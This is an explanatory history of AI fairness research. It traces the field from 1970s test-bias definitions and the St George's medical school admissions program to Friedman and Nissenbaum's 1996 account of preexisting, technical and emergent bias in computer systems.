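# From Bias in Computer Systems to AI Fairness Research, 1996 to 2026

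## How a program can learn unfairness from past decisions

AI fairness research is the study of how computer systems come to discriminate unfairly between people, and how to measure and reduce that discrimination. It belongs mainly to computer science, though lawyers, philosophers and social scientists have contributed a good deal. Its usual subjects are programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers, recognise faces or predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the first general account of the problem in 1996, but few computer scientists worked on it for about a decade. The field now has its own conference and a large literature, and the systems it studies have become common. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. In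 *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she notes that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners.

A program can discriminate because someone wrote a bad rule into it. Most of the research since about 2008 is about programs that learn their rules from records of past decisions, so they can discriminate in ways no programmer wrote or intended.

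### Two senses of "bias"

Friedman and Nissenbaum define a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Calling a system biased in this sense is a moral judgement.

Statisticians use the same word with no moral content. The statistical bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value, over many repetitions, and the true value:

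statistical bias = E[estimate] − true value

where E stands for the average. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too high has a statistical bias and wrongs nobody. The reverse can also happen. Suppose an employer's staff hire half the applicants from one group and a quarter of the applicants from another, although the two groups are equally good. A program that estimates those two shares exactly has no statistical bias as a forecast of what the staff will do, and anyone who hires by its forecasts will repeat the staff's discrimination.

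The two senses often occur together, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they discuss bias. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers "inaccurate" results along with unjust and discriminatory ones. Many systems are biased in both senses, such as a face recogniser that makes errors and makes them more often on dark-skinned women. But greater accuracy fixes the moral problem only if the quantity that the system predicts is itself free of discrimination.

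### Rules learned from examples

A programmer can write a hiring rule into code, such as one that rejects anyone without a high school diploma, and a critic who obtains the code can find that rule and argue about it. In machine learning, the developer instead gives the computer past examples, called training data. Each example describes one person by a set of features, such as degree, years of experience and address, and includes a label, which is the recorded outcome the developer wants to predict. A learning procedure searches for the rule that reproduces the labels with the least error. That rule, called a model, then scores new people whose outcomes are not yet known.

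In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained this process, which they called data mining, to the EEOC when employers were beginning to use it. They began with the choice of label. No personnel file has a column for "good employee", so the developer has to pick something measurable instead, such as whom the staff hired, how long people stayed, or how much they sold. Reasonable people will disagree about the choice, and each option can affect a protected group more or less than the others.

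Labels are very often proxies, which are recorded quantities that stand in for others. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives the standard example from criminal justice. Courts want to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release, but data exist only on whom the police arrest, not on who commits crimes. There is reason to think that arrests, especially for drugs, over-represent minority populations that the police watch more closely. A model that fits the arrest records well will reproduce any such over-representation.

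Prejudice enters a model even more directly when the label is itself a human decision. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) gives the example of résumé screening. If a company has hired more men than women, the training data contain that pattern and the model is likely to pick it up, even though it can draw on the judgement of many recruiters rather than the beliefs of one. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. The records don't mark those rejections as mistakes, so the learning procedure treats them as correct answers and the model goes on rejecting similar applicants.

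Ordinary testing will not expose the fault. Developers usually set some of the records aside, run the finished model on them and count how often its predictions match the labels. The same staff produced these records and the ones used for training, so a model that has learned their prejudice will match well. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, makes this point about "tainted examples". Correcting them, Barocas adds, requires knowing how a person would have performed under non-discriminatory circumstances, and no dataset holds that information.

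Problems remain even when the labels are accurate. An employer learns how well people perform only by hiring them, so it has no performance records for the applicants it turned away. Chouldechova and Roth raise the same problem for prisoners whom a court never releases. They also show how a model can be less accurate for a minority group simply because the group is smaller. If most students in the majority group hire tutors and take a college entrance test several times, reporting only their best score, while students in the minority group take it once, a given score means different things in the two groups. A procedure that minimises total error and cannot fit both groups at once will fit the larger one, so the errors will be concentrated in the smaller one.

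These problems do not make human judgement the safer choice. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that data mining could reduce discrimination by limiting the room for individual prejudice, but they objected to the belief that it would do so automatically.

### An invented employer

Suppose an employer has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, all equally qualified. Its staff hired 50 of the As and 25 of the Bs. Group membership here is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in the records, in this case being hired, so the base rates are 50% for A and 25% for B. They differ even though the groups are equally qualified, because the label, hired or not hired, records the staff's decisions rather than the applicants' ability.

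The employer wants to be fair and deletes the group column before training. The only feature left is the district where each applicant lives. Most As live in district 1 and most Bs in district 2. Within each group, the staff hired applicants from both districts at the same rate.

| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Past hires | Hiring rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 90 | 10 | 45 + 2.5 = 47.5 | 47.5% |
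| District 2 | 10 | 90 | 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 | 27.5% |

(Doubling every number gets rid of the half-persons and changes none of the percentages.)

The model gives every resident of district 1 a score of 47.5% and every resident of district 2 a score of 27.5%. The average score is 0.9 × 47.5 + 0.1 × 27.5 = 45.5% in group A and 0.1 × 47.5 + 0.9 × 27.5 = 29.5% in group B. Deleting the group column has narrowed the gap from 25 points to 16. The remaining gap exists because the district serves as a proxy for the group.

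How much of the gap remains after the group column is deleted depends on how segregated the districts are. Let s be the difference between the share of As and the share of Bs who live in district 1, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the two groups are equal in size and the districts mirror each other, as they do here, the gap in scores is s² times the original gap, or 0.64 × 25 = 16. The gap would disappear if the districts were evenly mixed (s = 0), and all of it would remain if they were completely segregated (s = 1).

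Suppose the employer accepts everyone who scores above 40%. All of district 1 passes and all of district 2 fails, so the employer accepts 90 of the 100 As and 10 of the 100 Bs. The gap was 25 percentage points in the staff's decisions and is now 80, because the cut-off turns a modest difference between the districts' scores into all or nothing. The gap also widens if the employer accepts no more people than before. If it has only 75 places and fills them by lot from the top-scoring district, it can expect to take 67.5% of the As and 7.5% of the Bs, a gap of 60 points. A model need not widen the gap it learned from, since here everyone would pass at a cut-off of 20% and nobody would at 50%. But this model widens the gap at every cut-off that separates the two districts.

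The same numbers illustrate the false positive rate, a measure that later became central to the field. Among people for whom an outcome did not occur, it is the share whom the model flagged. Here, "flagged" means accepted, and the outcome is having been hired by the staff. The staff rejected 50 As, and the model accepts the 45 of them who live in district 1, so the false positive rate for A is 90%. The staff rejected 75 Bs, of whom 7.5 live in district 1, so the rate for B is 10%. A false positive helps a job applicant, but it can send a defendant to jail when a model wrongly marks them as dangerous. Since all the applicants were equally qualified, "false" here means only that the model disagreed with the staff. An error rate is only as trustworthy as the labels used to calculate it, and the same is true of calibration, the property that a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency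 of the outcome in every group.

Real employers have faced the district problem. The company Evolv built a tool to predict which employees would soon quit, and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst's testimony, Evolv knew that residential segregation could tie that distance to race and removed it from the model, while other companies kept it. This case is harder than the invented one because a long commute may really lead people to quit. In the invented example, the district has no bearing on anyone's ability, so the employer loses nothing useful by dropping it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to determine how closely a useful feature must track a protected group before an employer should worry about it.

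### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, set out in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Treating someone differently because of such an attribute is called disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. A plaintiff can win a disparate impact case without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

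The US Supreme Court established the second idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), whose facts, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, resemble the invented employer's. Before the Act took effect, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, confined Black workers to its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule continued to perform satisfactorily in the better jobs. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the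 workers, holding that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless they relate to job performance. The diploma rule was written by people rather than learned from data, but like the district in the example, it carried the effects of earlier segregation into decisions that did not explicitly consider race.

In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disproportionate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

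If the invented staff preferred As because they were As, they committed disparate treatment. The model reproduces the same discrimination without receiving the group, so a court would probably have to treat its 90% and 10% as a question of disparate impact, unless the employer had picked the district to keep Bs out. The employer's defence would be weak, because its model predicts whom the staff liked and nobody has compared its scores with performance on the job. Evolv's distance measure would be much easier to defend. Barocas and Selbst warned that the doctrine is poorly suited to models that are "too good", which accurately predict something an employer may legitimately want but exclude a protected group as a result.

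Computer scientists found both concepts useful because they could turn each into a test of a program. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that direct discrimination is easy to recognise in a learned system because the protected attribute is among the inputs and the model uses it. An investigator can also measure unequal outcomes by experiment, but this does not establish what caused them, which matters both to the employer's defence and to the choice of remedy.

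American disparate impact law is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they pressed employers to discriminate by race to even out their results. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a selection practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Neither step repeals Title VII. Private plaintiffs can still sue under it, and state agencies can still enforce their own laws, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains.

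### The question for the history

The two-district example needs only arithmetic, and American courts had been dealing with neutral-looking rules since 1971. Yet in 2018 Chouldechova and Roth described fairness in machine learning as a niche topic with "a trickle of papers produced every year" from about 2008, which had become a major subfield only in the previous two years. They linked the concern to a steady stream of findings that data-driven methods encode existing human biases and introduce new ones. They also noted that over the same decade machine learning had moved from advertisements and spam filters into lending, policing and bail. Because the findings and the stakes grew over the same period, the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the field's growth. How did a concern about badly designed programs become a field about learning from data, and what part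 did demonstrations on real data play?

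## Test scores, insurance and a medical school's admissions program before 1996

American psychologists had worked out much of the mathematics of fairness by 1976, and by 1982 a London medical school was screening applicants with a program that copied its staff's prejudices. Computer scientists took little notice of either. The psychologists studied written tests rather than software, but Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) point out in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that a test's questions correspond to a model's features, and that marking a test usually means adding up points, which is also how a simple linear model calculates a score.

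The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted this work. Title VII of the Act covers employers, and Title VI forbids universities and other bodies that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Universities and employers both relied on tests, and people soon asked whether those tests discriminated in ways the Act prohibited.

### Cleary's definition of test bias

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Colleges used the SAT, an admissions test, to forecast how well applicants would do in their courses, so the definition starts from a forecast. Take a set of past students and find the straight line that best predicts their college grades from their test scores:

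predicted grade = a + b × score

Statisticians call this a regression line. It has the smallest total squared error over all the students, but its predictions can still be consistently too high or too low for members of a particular group. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group when this happens. If students from one group keep earning better grades than the line predicts, a college that relies on it will turn away applicants from that group who would have done as well as others it admits. Predictions that are too high favour the group.

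Cleary then applied the definition to Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. She identified the Black students from admissions office information, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found no significant difference at the two eastern colleges and, contrary to some expectations, little evidence overall that the SAT was a biased predictor of grades.

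Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. On its face, this means the test favoured them, but Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that both the test and the grades could be biased against Black students, the grades more so. Cleary's method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes the grades are unbiased. An employer that trains a model on its own past hiring decisions has the same problem.

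### Rival definitions

The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that the discussion had wrongly assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure of success. He and others also saw that a test could satisfy Cleary's definition while its mistakes fell very unevenly on groups with different base rates. Thorndike proposed looking at how a college uses the scores. Under his definition, selection is fair if the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed is the same in every group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that a college should select the same share of the people who would succeed in each group.

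A hypothetical example shows how these definitions conflict. A college has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and it admits everyone who passes its test. Suppose we could know which applicants would graduate if admitted.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test and get in | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, would graduate | 48 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Fail the test | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, would graduate | 8 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
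| All who would graduate | 56 | 32 |
| Thorndike: admitted ÷ all who would graduate | 60/56 = 1.07 | 20/32 = 0.63 |
| Cole: share of would-be graduates admitted | 48/56 = 86% | 16/32 = 50% |

The test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. Someone who passes has an 80% chance of graduating and someone who fails has a 20% chance, whichever group they come from, so the same prediction rule is right for both groups. But the college is using the test unfairly by both Thorndike's definition and Cole's. Half of the Bs who would graduate are not admitted, compared with one in seven of the As. The test is equally informative about everyone, but far more Bs fail it, and the 20% of those 80 Bs who would graduate make up half of all the Bs who would.

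The college could meet Thorndike's standard by also admitting about 14 of the Bs who failed, chosen by lot. It would then be accepting Bs with a 20% chance of graduating while rejecting As with the same chance. That would violate the definition Robert Guion proposed for employment in 1966, under which people equally likely to succeed on the job should be equally likely to be hired. To meet Cole's standard without changing its policy for group A, the college would have to admit about 57 of the 80 Bs who failed, because only one in five of them would graduate.

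Thorndike accepted that a definition based on individuals' predicted performance and one based on group results "will always be in conflict". Richard Darlington made this precise in the same year by translating the definitions into correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one (negative values mean that one falls as the other rises). Write r(group, score) for the correlation between group membership and test score, and likewise for the other pairs. Darlington's four criteria for a fair test are:

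1. Cleary's: r(group, score) = r(group, success) / r(score, success)
2. Thorndike's: r(group, score) = r(group, success)
3. No direct effect of group on score once success is taken into account: r(group, score) = r(group, success) × r(score, success)
4. No correlation at all: r(group, score) = 0

The first two criteria can both hold only if r(group, success) stays the same when divided by r(score, success). That requires either a test that predicts success perfectly or a group membership uncorrelated with success. Real tests rarely meet either condition. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the translation of Cleary's criterion probably works only when the three quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, a condition Darlington did not mention. Computer scientists proved related incompatibility results in 2016, during a dispute over criminal risk scores.

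Darlington drew a graph for the case where group and success have a correlation of 0.2. These are the values of r(group, score) that each criterion would call fair:

| | Fairly good test, r(score, success) = 0.5 | Weak test, r(score, success) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (Cleary) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Criterion 2 (Thorndike) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Criterion 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Criterion 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the criterion in the top row, the worse a test predicts success, the more strongly its scores may correlate with group membership and still count as fair. If r(score, success) falls below 0.2, no test can be fair by this criterion, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. Under the third criterion, a test that predicts success less well must correlate less with group membership. Thorndike's criterion is the geometric mean of the other two, but Darlington warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying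 nobody".

### Why the debate faded

Interest in quantitative definitions of test fairness peaked in March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered, among other criteria, requiring equal rates of correct acceptance and of correct rejection in every group, which computer scientists reintroduced forty years later as "equalized odds". They did not recommend it, arguing that group parity was unworkable and could legitimize the discrimination it was meant to correct. After that issue, research on such definitions mostly stopped.

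Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the competing definitions, which left no clear way to say when one was preferable to another. Several participants had anticipated the problem. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that people had to deal with them explicitly. Darlington had suggested a way to do so in 1971. An institution would state, as a number, how much it valued admitting members of a disadvantaged group, and then look for the test that best served both performance and that value. The number would be a policy decision that no statistical analysis could supply.

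Meanwhile, the public was arguing about whether colleges should use the tests at all, which the formulas did not address. The Association of Black Psychologists, formed in 1969, called for a moratorium on standardised tests, which it said maintained the denial of economic opportunity. In 1974 the NAACP demanded a moratorium on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that interviews would let in more subjective prejudice. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that the profession and the public often disagreed about fairness, and that thirty years of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

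Test makers turned to a smaller problem they could solve, which was bias in individual questions. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed calling a question unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to get it right, whatever group they belong to. The usual measure of ability is the score on the whole test, so the comparison can identify a question that is unusually hard for one group but misses a disadvantage that affects every question equally. The method still became standard in education.

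In 1981, with no public debate, the US Employment Service began to rank each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. This makes the reported scores roughly independent of group, as in Darlington's fourth criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that the practice had become highly controversial by the middle of the decade and that Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Psychologists had stopped trying to settle test fairness statistically fifteen years before the ban.

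### Actuarial fairness

According to *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), American life insurance companies started charging Black customers more than white ones in 1881. When civil rights activists objected, the companies pointed to differences in average death rates. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. His opponents cited the mortality figures. Chappelle and his allies talked about what Black Americans could achieve in the future, a question that figures on past deaths could not settle. The bill passed, and five other states adopted similar laws.

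The argument returned in the 1970s, during the controversy over redlining, the refusal of banks and insurers to serve certain neighbourhoods. Civil rights and feminist campaigners said that pricing insurance by sorting people into risk classes was discriminatory. The industry answered with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. It promoted the idea in advertisements and described pricing as a complex technical matter that activists did not understand.

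Suppose that, for some type of policy, the average yearly claim is $600 for one sex and $400 for the other. A single price of $500 covers the insurer's costs. Under actuarial fairness, that price is unjust because the sex with lower claims pays $100 too much and the other pays $100 too little, and the remedy is to charge two prices. The campaigners thought charging two prices was unjust. Nobody knows what a particular customer will claim, so "their own risk" is the average for the class the insurer puts them in, and a careful person in the expensive class pays $600 like everyone else there.

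By the early 1980s, according to Ochigame, the insurers' campaign had defeated attempts to pass a federal law requiring unisex insurance. Fair, Isaac & Company sold the scorecards that lenders used to rate borrowers. In the 1970s, it also appealed to statistical objectivity, to prevent an extension of anti-discrimination law that would have banned the scorecards.

Like Cleary's definition, actuarial fairness treats a system as unfair when it predicts wrongly. Under either definition, an accurate forecast of a disadvantage is acceptable even if earlier discrimination caused the disadvantage. But Cleary offered her definition as a way to check a test, while the insurers used theirs to argue that no law was needed. Ochigame, who also criticizes present-day fairness research, notes that researchers now usually treat fairness and accuracy as separate aims that can compete.

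### The program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so staff did most of the selecting when they read the application forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the readers, set out in the 1970s to write a program that would save his colleagues this work and, he hoped, treat applicants more consistently than they did.

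Lowry and Macpherson's editorial *A blot on the profession* (*British Medical Journal*, 5 March 1988) describes how Franglen analysed the way staff made their choices, wrote a program to do the same, and kept modifying it. (The AI Incident Database's copy is misdated 1998.) By 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, both the computer and the human assessors graded the applicants that year, and administrators took the match as proof that the program could replace people. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

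The national application form did not ask about race. The medical school's admissions program classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth, and it made non-Caucasians and women less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record.

William Evans, a junior administrator at the school, raised the problem internally in 1984. According to Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there who later wrote an account of the affair, a confidential memo records that Evans's manager told him to keep it quiet, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Collier had worked on discrimination for years. He had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the students he interviewed, and he wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected its applicants. He got one reply, which did not address his concerns.

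In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open door while Evans was using the program. He saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19. He then asked Evans to change the entry to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. Franglen came into the room, and Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop. Franglen answered, "It used to be worse."

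Collier published these numbers more than thirty years later, but the official inquiry's findings support them. According to IEEE Spectrum, the inquiry found a 15-point penalty for having a non-European name and an average penalty of three points for being a woman. These add up to 18, the difference between 19 and 37.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. The school interviewed only about 500 people, so prejudice may have determined who got as many as one in eight of the interviews.

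Few people had suspected St George's of bias, because it had more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. In *Figure it out*, Younge (1995) explains why the program's bias did not show in these figures. Many minority applicants whom the school had passed over got good exam results and came in through clearing, the process by which British universities fill places still empty in late summer. Clearing accounted for 37% of the non-Caucasian students, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students.

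The commission did not serve a formal notice on the school. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Collier's colleagues ostracised him and told him he would never be a professor. He became one years later and received a public apology.

### Whether the program learned from data

Some later accounts describe the program as an early case of machine learning. The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit concerned with the harms of algorithms, writes that the school trained it on a sample of past screenings. According to the editorial, however, Franglen studied his colleagues' decisions himself and adjusted the program until it matched them. He may have got some of the weights by statistical analysis, since he told an internal review that the rules came from data on earlier admissions, but nothing in the contemporary account suggests that the program could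 adjust itself.

In a broader sense the program did learn from data. The staff's gradings served as its labels, and it was judged by its agreement with them. The 1979 test therefore could not have revealed the prejudice, and a program without the penalties would probably have scored worse. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

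Someone at St George's had to decide that the program should work out each applicant's race and attach a penalty to it. The invented employer's hiring model never received the applicants' group, but their districts served as a substitute. In American terms, what St George's did is disparate treatment, and it was easy to demonstrate once somebody looked. Collier changed two entries on the form, kept the rest the same, and saw the score change. The same test would find nothing in the employer's model, because it has no entry for the group to change.

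### Why the case founded no field

By 1988, there was documented evidence, including numbers and an official finding, that a program built to imitate human decisions had reproduced their discrimination. The evidence was convincing and came from real data, but it did not start a research field, which suggests that such evidence is not enough to start one.

One reason is that people saw the affair as a scandal about doctors. The editorial appeared in a medical journal, and its title refers to the medical profession. The commission did recommend that all staff who use a selection program find out what it contains, but its other main proposals were about training staff, sharing responsibility and recording applicants' race. The government's response in Parliament (Hansard, 1988) was to promise talks on monitoring admissions by ethnic origin, and it did not mention computers. The affair did lead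 to measurement of medical schools, though not of software. Monitoring of university applicants began in 1990, and McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, then followed 6,901 people who had applied that year to any of the 28 British medical schools, to see whether minority applicants were at a disadvantage.

The program also gave computer scientists little to work on. Its fault was a penalty that anyone could read in the code, and the school dealt with it by discarding the program. A model that finds its own substitutes for race is a much harder technical problem, but St George's did not have one. American credit bureaus had been widely adopting automated scoring since the 1960s, so its rarity is a less convincing explanation for the lack of research. But Fair, Isaac and the insurers presented the accuracy of their scores as proof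 that the scores were fair, and the psychologists who could have questioned this had given up on finding a definition of fairness.

The case drew attention again once more people were interested in the subject. Besides the editorial, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* lists three reports of the case, one from 2013 and two from 2016.

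## The first general account of biased computer systems, 1996 to 2007

The inquiry at St George's had dealt with one program at one school. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist then at Colby College, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wanted an account of bias that would fit any program. They published a short version in 1993 and the full one, "Bias in Computer Systems", in 1996 in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. They examined 17 systems from banking, commerce, computer science, education, medicine and law, most of which they knew only from published literature. For each bias they found, they asked how it had got into the system. They sorted the answers into categories and refined the categories by trying them on more cases. They ran no experiments and proposed no formula for fairness.

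### Systematic and unfair

Friedman and Nissenbaum define a biased computer system as one that discriminates both systematically and unfairly. Discrimination is unfair when it denies people something good, or gives them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

They explained the definition with an imaginary program that advises a lender. If it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it is biased, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone repays a loan. If it gives poor ratings to people who have repeatedly failed to pay their bills, it also discriminates systematically, but on reasonable grounds. If a random glitch corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, that applicant suffers an injustice, but the program isn't biased, since the next glitch could affect anyone.

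A systematic error can also be disastrous without being a bias. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile batteries tracked incoming missiles less accurately the longer they ran without a restart, and this fault contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans. Friedman and Nissenbaum left the fault out of their analysis because it did not involve unfairness.

Anyone with test scores and grades can check whether a test meets Cleary's definition of bias, but to apply Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, someone must first judge which grounds are reasonable. Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted this. They wrote that whether a program carrying out an affirmative action policy is biased depends on whether the policy is fair, which they did not try to settle.

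### Where the bias comes from

"Bias in Computer Systems" opens with a case about airline reservations. In the 1980s two reservation systems dominated American travel agencies: Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, and Apollo, which belonged to United. Both ranked itineraries higher if they stayed with one carrier throughout. If a traveller flew American from Phoenix to New York and then continued to London, the system would rank American's flight to London above the British competitor's, although the traveller had to change planes either way. Foreign airlines flew few routes inside the United States, so this ranking systematically put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage was worse because the screen showed only two to five options at a time, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

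Friedman and Nissenbaum called a bias preexisting if it comes from institutions, practices or attitudes that existed before the system. One of their examples was a loan program that marks down applicants from "undesirable" neighbourhoods because the client or the designer holds a stereotype about who lives there. Such a bias can also be unintentional. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a report on a workshop for interface designers, cites a 1987 study in which Charles Huff and Joel Cooper found that people designing educational software sometimes unknowingly made it suit boys better than girls.

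The British Nationality Act program was a more formal case of preexisting bias. In the 1980s Marek Sergot and colleagues in London translated the 1981 Act into logical rules so that a computer could work out who was a British citizen. Under the Act as it then stood, an unmarried British mother could pass her citizenship to her child but an unmarried British father could not, because the law recognised a man as the father only of his legitimate children. The programmers translated the law accurately and added no prejudice of their own, so the program discriminated as the law did.

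Technical bias comes from the way designers solve technical problems. The small screens of Sabre and Apollo are one example. Another is the scheduler on a time-sharing computer, which decides whose job runs next when many people share the machine. A common method gives each new job a short turn and moves it to a lower-priority queue if it doesn't finish. Jobs in that queue run only when the queues above it are empty. Short jobs finish quickly, which suits most users, but on a busy machine new ones keep arriving, and people with long jobs may wait indefinitely. This disadvantage is unintended and would be small on a quiet machine.

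Emergent bias appears only after people start using a system, because the users or the society differ from what the designers assumed. "Bias in Computer Systems" gives the example of software that teaches mathematics through competitive games, used by children whose culture discourages competition and values cooperation.

### Matching doctors to hospitals

Friedman and Nissenbaum's most detailed case was the national program that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital posts. Students rank the hospital programs, the programs rank the students, and an algorithm pairs them. Critics said that it favoured the hospitals whenever the two sides' wishes conflicted. To show how, Friedman and Nissenbaum reproduced a small example with two students and two programs, each with one place:

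| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student I | Program A | Program B |
| Student II | Program B | Program A |
| Program A | Student II | Student I |
| Program B | Student I | Student II |

The algorithm first looks for a student and a program that rank each other first, and finds none. It then looks for pairs in which the program gets its first choice and the student gets their second. It finds two, A with II and B with I, makes those matches and stops.

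If the roles in that step are reversed, the algorithm looks for pairs in which the student gets a first choice and the program a second. It matches I with A and II with B, so both students get their first choices. Economists call both results stable, meaning that no student and program would rather have each other than the partners they were given. In the original result, for instance, Student I would rather be at A, but A already has the student it prefers. The four rankings give no reason to choose one result over the other, but the order of the algorithm's steps always produces the one that favors the hospitals.

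The hospitals' advantage meets both parts of the definition because it is systematic and nothing about the students justifies it. Whether it is a preexisting or technical bias depends on whether the people who built the match meant to favour hospitals. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the algorithm in the late 1990s to favour the students, but calculated that the change would affect only about one applicant in a thousand.

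Rural hospitals also did badly year after year, but Friedman and Nissenbaum did not call the match biased against them. Many students preferred to work in cities, and the algorithm treated rural and urban programs' rankings the same way. The outcome was systematic but, in their view, not unfair. A theorem Roth proved in 1986 supports this distinction. If a hospital has unfilled places in one stable matching, it receives the same students in every other stable matching. Putting students first would therefore not have helped or hurt a rural hospital with empty places. To send it more students, the algorithm would have to keep apart a student and a program that preferred each other to their assigned matches.

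Faithfully carrying out people's preferences is a good defence only when the preferences are acceptable. If hospitals ranked women lower because they were women, the match would follow those rankings just as faithfully, and the result would be preexisting bias.

Friedman and Nissenbaum used the match's treatment of married couples as an example of emergent bias. When the match began in the 1950s, few couples took part, and the algorithm had no good way of placing two people near each other. As many more women entered medicine, more couples took part, and the same algorithm put a sizeable group at a disadvantage. The organisers changed it to place couples more fairly, which Friedman and Nissenbaum presented as the right response.

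### Remedies, and bias in use

Friedman and Nissenbaum advised designers to consider bias from the moment they negotiate a system's specification with the client. Designers should learn which groups existing practice disadvantages, and test prototypes with people they might otherwise overlook. To prevent technical bias, they should imagine how the algorithm will work in use. An alphabetical list, for example, is easy to search but favours whoever comes first, while a random order is fairer but less convenient. To limit emergent bias, designers should state clearly whom a system is for and repair it when circumstances change. Some clients may want the bias, such as an airline that owns a reservation system, and a designer who objects would then need the profession's support. Friedman and Nissenbaum therefore wanted freedom from bias to become a standard criterion of quality, alongside reliability,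 accuracy and efficiency.

They also held that bias is a property of a system in use, not of a program on its own. The scheduler is biased only when demand exceeds the machine's capacity. An AIDS education program that assumes a high level of literacy is fine for college students, but in a shopping mall it is unfair to people who read less well.

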